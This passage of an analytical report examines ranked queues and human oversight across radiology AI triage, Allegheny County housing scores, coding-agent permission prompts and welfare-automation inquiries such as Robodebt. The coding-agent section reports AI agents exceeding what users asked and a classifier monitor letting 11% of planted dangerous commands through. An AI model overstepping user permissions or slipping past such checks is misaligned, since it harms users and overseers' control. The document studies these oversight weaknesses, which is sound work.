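Simulations of radiology departments point to the same risks. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) modelled a university hospital using its own arrival and reporting rates. They warn that X-rays with critical findings that the AI misses go to the end of the list and can wait dangerously long, and they tested a way to counteract this. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates several AI tools sharing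 one reading list and finds that they can also delay patients with urgent conditions the tools are not designed to detect. A study that measured waits only for the conditions the tools target would miss this delay.

### Flagged scans in working hospitals

Field studies show that flagged scans often get faster attention, but the gain varies widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a fall from several days to 91 minutes for lung clots found by chance on cancer patients' scans. It also cites a fall from 75 minutes to 69 for brain bleeds in an emergency setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes a study in which reporting time fell from 67 minutes to 59.

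Most of this variation probably comes from how long the scans waited before. Flagging can save hours on a scan that would have waited all day, but little time on one that doctors already treat as an emergency. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found this pattern with a single product for detecting brain bleeds. Doctors opened flagged scans of inpatients and outpatients significantly sooner, but the difference for emergency scans was not significant.

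The choice of comparison also affects the apparent gain. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that ran for three months at Geisinger, a US health system, and moved routine head scans into the urgent category when it detected a bleed. The researchers compared time to diagnosis for the promoted scans and for those that stayed routine, which counts any delay to routine scans as part of the benefit. In the worked example with half the scans flagged, flagged scans wait 88 minutes less than unflagged ones but only 44 minutes less than they would in arrival order. This overstatement is much smaller if the software promotes few scans.

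*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each level of urgency. Eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays in an order set by AI, which also drafted the reports. Turnaround time ran from the start of a reading session to the finished report.

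| AI rating | X-rays | Median turnaround in arrival order | Median turnaround with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

Reordering a fixed amount of work cannot shorten the wait for every group. The drafted reports must have helped, since the median time per X-ray fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The first session was also part of the department's live work, while the second used saved X-rays. The study shows that critical X-rays moved ahead of the others, but it cannot separate the benefit of the new order from that of the drafting tool. It also cannot show what would happen to low-priority X-rays in a department with AI ranking but no faster way to write reports.

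### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

The strongest evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary-care staff requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The AI moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reporting on randomly chosen days and left the order unchanged on the others. Staff could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order.

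When AI prioritised X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days with or without prioritisation. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting.

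Part of the 13-hour gain may have come from longer waits in the comparison group. Reports often took longer than a day, so X-rays from different days probably waited in the same queue. A flagged X-ray from a prioritised day could then overtake a comparison X-ray from the day before. The trial's published reporting times also cover all X-rays in each group, so they do not show how much longer unflagged patients waited on prioritised days.

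Earlier reports probably did not bring earlier diagnoses because patients then joined other queues. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on 34 interviews with staff at the trial's hospitals. Accounts from two of the hospitals fit the pattern that the load formula predicts. A radiologist at one compared same-day CT scans to squeezing a balloon, because doing some scans sooner delays something else. The other had enough staff to offer same-day CT before the AI arrived, so people there saw little need for the AI.

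An earlier study by some of the same researchers had cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, reported each X-ray immediately and sent suitable patients straight to a same-day CT scan. The difference suggests that a faster first step helps only if hospitals reserve capacity at the next step. But the earlier study included only 49 cancers, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

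### Whether readers relax on unflagged scans

A queue can also affect how carefully staff read scans. If they come to treat unflagged scans as safe, a patient whose cancer the system missed waits longer and then gets a less careful reading. Woznitza and colleagues call this loss of attention "vigilance fatigue" and warn that reviewing many flagged X-rays in a row could cause it, though their trial did not measure it.

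In the Singapore study, radiologists' median time on X-rays that the AI rated normal fell by 90%, from two minutes to 12 seconds, compared with a 36% fall for critical ones. Twelve seconds may be enough, because approving a ready-made normal report is much faster than writing one, and these radiologists had seen the same X-rays before. They also rejected at least one AI finding in 47% of all the X-rays, so they were not simply accepting its output. But they added a missed finding to only 3% of the reports. The AI may have missed little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking for what it missed. Sridharan and colleagues did not check the reports' accuracy, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

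In LungIMPACT, the AI marked the X-rays of 503 patients with cancer as abnormal in some way, and the hospital's report also noted an abnormality in 450 of them (89%). The AI called the X-rays of another 55 patients with cancer normal, and the report noted an abnormality in only 22 of those (40%). The 33 patients whose X-rays both the AI and the report called normal waited a median of 177 days for diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal.

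This could be because readers relaxed after seeing that the AI had found nothing, or because some early cancers are hard for both people and software to see. The figures combine both groups in the trial, and staff in each could see the AI's findings, so there is no comparison with readers working without the AI. A better test would hide the AI's result on a random sample of X-rays and check whether readers found more of the cancers it had missed.

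By contrast, Stavropoulou and colleagues report that some radiographers tended to go along with an AI flag even when they suspected it was false, because they would be responsible if they dismissed a real cancer. This would send more people for CT scans and lengthen that queue for everyone. The radiographers' worry resembles the fear of blame that may have influenced Kentucky's judges, but the evidence comes from interviews, and there is no count of how often this happened.

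Studies over many months are scarce, and none described here tracked how the same staff treated unflagged cases from month to month. The Geisinger model ran live for three months. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* compares the periods before and after an emergency department replaced arrival order with AI notifications for brain bleeds in 2018. That comparison cannot by itself show whether habits shifted during the later period. LungIMPACT lasted 17 months and found no significant effect on time to CT or diagnosis in any quarter, but this is weak evidence about whether readers became less careful. The Allegheny hotline provides better evidence of a queue habit forming than any of these radiology studies. Its overwhelmed screeners sorted some reports into a low-priority pile before seeing a score.

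### A housing list ranked by score

Allegheny County, which runs that hotline, also ranks homeless people for long-term housing. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reports that staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households in 2019, while about 800 homes became available. With more than two households for every vacancy, the ranking determines who gets a home at all, whereas a radiology department eventually reads nearly every scan.

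When the county set up a central list in 2015, it first offered housing in order of arrival. *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2021) reports that the list eventually reached 2,500, far more than the number of homeless people in the county. One man joined because his grandmother had threatened to throw him out for not washing the dishes, and he no longer needed housing by the time staff offered it. Housing providers sometimes had to call 20 people to fill one place, and occupancy in one programme fell from 90% to 33%.

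In late 2015, the county stopped adding many people who were only at risk of losing their homes, because its queue had overflowed. Managers openly adopted this tighter threshold as policy, rather than letting it drift. The radiology studies offer no comparable case. In LungIMPACT, the AI software stayed the same throughout the trial.

In January 2016 the county stopped ranking families by order of arrival and began using a score from a questionnaire on matters such as health, drug use and self-harm. Families who scored 8 or less could join the list for short-term help with rent and rehousing, while those who scored 9 or more could join only the list for permanent housing with support, which had fewer places. A score of 8 put a family at the top of the first list, while a 9 put it near the bottom of the second. Families who scored from 9 to 12 therefore fell into what staff called the "black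 hole" and were less likely to get housing than those who scored 8, although the county considered them needier.

In late 2018 the county let families in the gap compete for both kinds of help. The share of families with a score of 8 who received housing then fell from 48% to 17%. Their needs had not necessarily changed, but they now had to compete with families who ranked above them. The black hole was a form of starvation caused by the original rules, so it had existed since launch rather than developing through drift.

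### A new score and a new order

In August 2020 the county replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which scores people from 1 to 10 using their existing county records. The first version predicted their risk of a jail booking, a mental-health hospital stay or frequent emergency-room visits. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022. They calculated new scores for people assessed before the change and found that these correlated only weakly with the old ones (0.22), so replacing the tool reordered the list substantially.

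Before the launch, a person's new-style score was almost unrelated to whether they entered a housing programme, after accounting for eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point was associated with about 35% higher odds of entering one. Cheng and colleagues caution that the pandemic changed housing policy and the mix of clients during the same period. But the county designed the score to set the order of the queue, and staff could do little to change a person's position in it, so the tool very probably caused much of the shift. Entering a programme did not guarantee a home, because some people turned down an offer or could not take it up.

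Staff had one way to move people up the list. They used a shorter questionnaire when the county held too little data about someone, and sometimes in other cases if they recorded a reason. The person's position then depended on whichever score was higher. The questionnaire set the position of 370 of the 399 people who answered it. Because places were limited, moving one person up the list moved others down.

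White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to receive this second assessment (24.5% against 11.8%), partly because the county had less complete data on White clients. Among clients who received it, White clients were also about twice as likely to enter a programme, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for eligibility and other factors. Second assessments may have corrected scores that were too low. But if staff used them more freely over time, the result would resemble a rising share of flagged scans. Comparing the periods before and after launch cannot show whether that happened.

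The county now checks the data and scores daily for unusual changes, and holds back suspicious scores until a person has reviewed them. This should catch some kinds of model drift, but it might not reveal a change in how often staff asked for a second assessment or raised a case for discussion because the score seemed wrong.

A person can also move down the list without any action by staff, because newcomers with higher scores are placed ahead of them from one day to the next. San Francisco's housing list works this way, and The Frisc reports an average wait of 108 days for an offer there. That average can be misleading if it leaves out people who never receive an offer, since they are the most affected when newcomers keep being placed ahead.

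Ageing, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits, could protect some people who are ranked low. Allegheny County gives priority to people who have been homeless for a long time, which works somewhat like ageing. But while there are far fewer homes than households, helping people who have waited longest means turning away others whom the county considers at greater risk.

### Empty beds and inactive cases

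The waiting-time formulas assume that staff can start the next case as soon as they finish the last, but housing staff first have to find the person. When the county filled emergency shelter beds from its central list, locating the person at the top often took two or three days, while the bed stayed empty. In March 2017 the county let most single adults go directly to shelters again. Over the next six months, average bed use was 96%, up from 80% in the same months a year earlier. A ranking that is fairer in principle can therefore reduce the number of people who receive help. But direct access also let shelters choose whom they served, which the central list was meant to prevent.

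The county required people on the long-term housing list to check in every 30 days to keep the list current. Anyone who missed a check-in became inactive until they made contact again. Under this rule and other changes, the list shrank from nearly 1,000 households in early 2017 to about 300 in late 2020. Cheng and colleagues describe a later version that required check-ins every 45 days and exempted people in shelters or street-outreach programmes.

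This is the closest the housing evidence comes to staff closing old cases unread. The county had worried that the rule would remove people who still needed help, but very few of those removed called back. Of the people staff had assessed and listed but not placed in a programme, 5% later received a new assessment and referral. The county took this as a sign that the process was working extremely well.

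Many of the others had probably found somewhere to live, as the man with the dishes did. But someone who had lost their phone, gone to jail or given up on the list would not have called back either, so not calling back is weak evidence that a person no longer needed housing. The county could check this against the records it already holds of jail bookings, hospital stays and shelter use. If inactive households appeared in those records more often than households that had confirmed they were safely housed, the list would be shorter partly because people who still needed housing had dropped off it.

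## Approval of AI agents' actions: usage records and a controlled test

A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, can wait for the developer's approval before it acts, whereas a person can lose their place on a housing list without anyone deciding that they should. Agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day, leaving a large record of how people supervise a machine. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the results.

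### How an agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, then needs to edit one and run the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in Manual mode the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The screen shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The developer can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and not be asked again about similar commands.

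The last choice creates a standing rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, a saved rule for a shell command normally applies to every later session in the same project, while permission to edit files ends with the session. Users can also write their own rules to allow certain actions, forbid them or require a prompt each time. Some rules permit far more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written.

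Users can also switch nearly all prompts off. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, blocks actions it rates as too risky. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan and edits nothing until the user accepts it. The first option on the approval screen accepts the plan and moves the session to auto mode, so one answer can replace many later ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes similar options in other products: permission for a whole session in GitHub's Copilot, and settings in Copilot and Cursor that skip all approvals.

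In Manual mode, a user who does nothing prevents the action. With prompts off, a user who does nothing lets it go ahead.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

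The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, so part of the rise may reflect who kept using the product. Following a fixed group of users, as Cha and colleagues did with doctors in Seoul, would show how much individuals changed. New users also began with prompts on, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves.

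Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this only weakly. A user who dislikes a command in Manual mode can refuse it at the prompt. With prompts off, the same user has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users watch no more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

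Many interruptions had little to do with catching a dangerous action. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is what one would expect if the agent had improved and staff had good reason to trust it more. But a model judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical users.

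### Approval rates and standing rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. But Anthropic gives no method for either figure, and the agent and its users were changing between the two posts. A 3% refusal rate may also be right if the agent proposes few bad commands.

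Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read some of what it asks them to approve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Users may therefore be putting their effort where their judgement matters most. However, rejecting a plan is often a request for another draft, and plans are a matter of taste in a way that test commands are not. The gap between the rejection rates for plans (39%) and commands (3%) does not by itself mean that users refuse too few commands.

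As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules as broad as the "python" one, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

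This growth is more likely to reflect drift than the approval rate is, because it comes from many small individual choices, not a policy. But a saved rule stays in place until someone removes it, and anyone who has ever created one remains in the count, so the share of users with a rule can keep rising even if nobody is becoming less careful.

Rules also change what the approval rate measures. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, 90 of them routine tests, and the developer refuses two of the other ten. The approval rate is 98%. If the developer creates a rule that approves the tests automatically, only ten prompts remain and the rate falls to 80%, although the developer refuses the same two commands. A rule that covers all 100 commands removes the refusals. ICE's edit of its detention tool had a similar effect because it replaced recommendations that supervisors used to override.

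### A planted dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

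Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's published totals break down as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, requiring approval from both a human and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

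The number of earlier prompts seemed to matter. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the alert fatigue in hospital records, and the test has the advantage that the correct response is known. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages describe different people. Quick, careless testers may have got through more prompts and so been more common in the later group. Randomly choosing when each tester saw the command would help prevent this, but Anthropic does not report whether the researchers did so, or how many testers were in the later group.

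A decline within a session is also different from a decline over months, because tiredness may pass overnight but a habit of clicking "yes" may persist. To measure the decline over months, researchers would have to test the same people at the same point in a session, once when they were new to the agent and again a year later.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low for developers protecting their own projects. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful, which would have raised the figure.

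The test used only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that a previous version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in its staff's sessions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but 52 cases are too few to measure the miss rate precisely.

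### Data from outside Anthropic

People were much better at refusing an AI's actions in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these.

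Several differences could explain why this is so far above 13.6%. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions warranted questioning. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad shell command among many harmless ones. Yan also used a different standard, which counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as going too far. Of the people who approved actions one by one, 88% allowed that call, which may have been reasonable. The experiments indicate that an approval rate depends on how often something is wrong and how easily a person can see it.

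Yan also tested standing rules. A separate group first chose whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data always, never or only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the request, by about 20 percentage points. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the study did not establish this. Yan also recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

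Developers report similar habits in their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is the most direct evidence of drift in individuals, but it relies on people's memory of their own behaviour. Most also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a reasonable way to ration attention if they actually do it.

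Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either, as the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Wu and colleagues note that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

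Activity logs offer a check on these self-reports. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. These early adopters did most of their checking after the agent had acted. At that point a developer can still fix a badly written function, but can't recover a deleted database that has no backup.

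### Inattention, trust or monitoring

Inattention best explains the results of the tester experiment, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and most people approved them. It explains everyday approval rates less well, because most commands are probably harmless and approving them quickly saves time with little risk.

Some developers may also read the prompt without understanding what they are approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows any code in that file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often either causes trouble, because they leave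 out sessions in which nothing went wrong. They do suggest that asking users to concentrate harder would not be enough.

People can reasonably trust a better tool even when they check it less well. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands and users stop 17% of them, so 83 get through. If a better agent later proposes only ten and users stop 5% of them, nine or ten get through. Neither the approval rate nor the tester experiment measures how often the agent proposes something dangerous.

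The evidence that users have switched to monitoring is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening, while 65% cited the agent misunderstanding the task. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If monitoring had fully replaced approval, these developers would probably have added other protections.

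Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring is also easier in software than in most fields, because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them. Anthropic's model judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, were irreversible. Correcting mistakes afterwards may be enough for the other actions, but a person or an automated system has to stop a mistaken irreversible action before it happens.

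### Automated checking becomes the default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that automated checking would replace approval of individual actions as the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the session returns to Manual mode.

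On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting setting for terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law, which still start in Manual mode. Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an "Auto-review" option in OpenAI's Codex that passes final approval to a separate reviewing agent.

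Anthropic announced the August change as a policy, but it built on habits that users had already developed without one. Anthropic cited the 97% approval rate and the spread of broad rules as evidence that manual review was failing. ICE had also changed its tool partly to match what staff were already doing. Unlike ICE, Anthropic published a test in which the right answer was known, and the results supported the change.

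Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure the overall risk in either mode.

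Auto mode's effect on a user depends on how they handled approvals before. It sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so a user who had allowed every "python" command now has those commands checked. A user who had read each prompt carefully loses a human check that may have been better than the automated one. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation does not make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

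The new default also makes later usage records harder to interpret, because a further rise in automatic approval could mean only that more people are keeping the default setting. Users who rarely see a prompt will get less practice at judging one. When repeated blocks return a session to Manual mode, these users will have to judge commands in the sessions that were hardest for the classifier. Bainbridge described operators who take over from an automated plant as being in the same position.

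## What official inquiries found

Anthropic announced the date on which automated checking would become the default, so that change was clearly a policy. Decisions at public agencies are often harder to trace. When one of their systems harms many people, an official inquiry can sometimes establish who decided what, because it can demand emails and legal advice and question witnesses. If the files record a decision to remove a human check, the removal was policy rather than drift, even if its effects took years to appear.

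Three of the systems described here, in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, cut people's benefits or demanded money back. The fourth decides how much home care older Australians receive.

### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. When the two did not match, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used to investigate by hand. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the official overview quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

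In late 2014 the department began to develop an automated replacement, later known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked. The system took a person's income for the year, divided it by the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported:

apparent undeclared income = annual income / 26 − income reported for the fortnight

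If the result was above zero, the department invited the person to prove they had reported correctly. If they did not, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the extra income would have ruled out.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and spends the second half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, so it wrongly counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in total. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

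The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that the department's debt calculation had stayed the same while the information going into it had changed, so checking the calculator would not have revealed the problem. The new default also put the burden of proof on recipients. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, and anyone who ignored the letter or could not find old payslips received a demand.

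The first warning came in 2014, before launch, when the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. On 12 February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent its proposal to the minister, who authorised further work on 20 February. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as part of a budget that included 51 proposals from the same portfolio. The paper that ministers saw did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the paper was being prepared.

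The scheme started as a pilot in 2015. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. People complained publicly that the debts were wrong. In January 2017 the department paused the system to improve recipients' experience of it, and several bodies began reviews. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days for its review instead of four weeks. The agency warned against portraying its work as an endorsement.

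The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also opened an investigation. At a meeting on 16 January, an official from the Department of Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department later handed it over but falsely said that the scheme had since changed and no longer needed a new law. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law and government policy, and the system resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

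The tribunal that heard welfare appeals also rejected averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the departments set up a way to identify significant rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions. Without these measures, the departments could keep using averaging on everyone else after a ruling cancelled one person's debt.

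The robodebt scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. By November it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

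### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. For years it took an "all or nothing" approach, under which parents who could not account for part of their costs could lose the entire benefit. If a parent received €10,000 but could not prove that they had paid €500 of their own share, the office could demand the full €10,000 instead of a proportionate amount.

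The Dutch parliament investigated childcare benefits twice. The 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the way the state ran the benefits had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, as the cabinet acknowledged. According to van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, the report left open why this had happened. The second inquiry produced *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Tweede Kamer, 2024).

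Automation played a smaller part than in Robodebt. From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk model scored new applications for childcare and housing benefit, and changes to existing ones, every month. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and made every decision. They also checked people selected by simpler rules, such as whether the benefit was large. New applicants received nothing until staff had finished checking, while people who had asked for a change kept receiving their old amount.

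Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for housing and 26,000 for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. The office did not assess how many of those decisions were right, so this rate does not show how good the model was at finding errors. It considered such an assessment impossible because the rules and the available information might have changed since.

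An applicant could also lose money by failing to answer a letter. In a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, staff asked 448 applicants for information, and 221 gave no answer or an incomplete one. Only 71 of these 221 received a reminder, and staff could cut the benefit without sending one. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so these proportions do not describe all 26,000 childcare cases.

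The 93,000 applications led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. At most about 6% of the people whose benefits were cut by staff objected. Managers could have mistaken this low rate for acceptance. The 2024 inquiry found that lawmakers had restricted how people could seek justice, and that the administrative courts had ignored distressing cases they knew about.

Other warnings also failed to bring a quick remedy. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised compensating a group of parents whose benefits it had stopped, but managers did not follow the advice. That August the national ombudsman publicly criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same case. The benefits office abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data-protection law. In the same month the data-protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

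Dienst Toeslagen later tested whether staff had been harsher to people selected by the model than to people selected by other checks, and found no sign of it. Staff made phone calls about 140 of 1,200 model-selected cases and 83 of 1,200 others. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a letter, 32% of those selected by the model received a reminder, compared with 7% of the others. Staff marked model-selected applicants for special handling more often, but this seldom led to another check.

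These results are some evidence that staff did not treat a high score as proof of wrongdoing, but they do not show that staff treated people fairly. The office also considered the people in the childcare comparison group high-risk, and the housing comparison group turned out to be unsuitable. The reviewers worked for the office and recorded which steps their colleagues had taken without judging whether those steps were right.

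### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Previously, staff had decided whether an overpaid claimant had meant to deceive the agency. MiDAS looked for differences between claimants' and employers' records, sent the claimant a questionnaire and could find fraud if no answer came within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could also spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when they had worked for only part of it.

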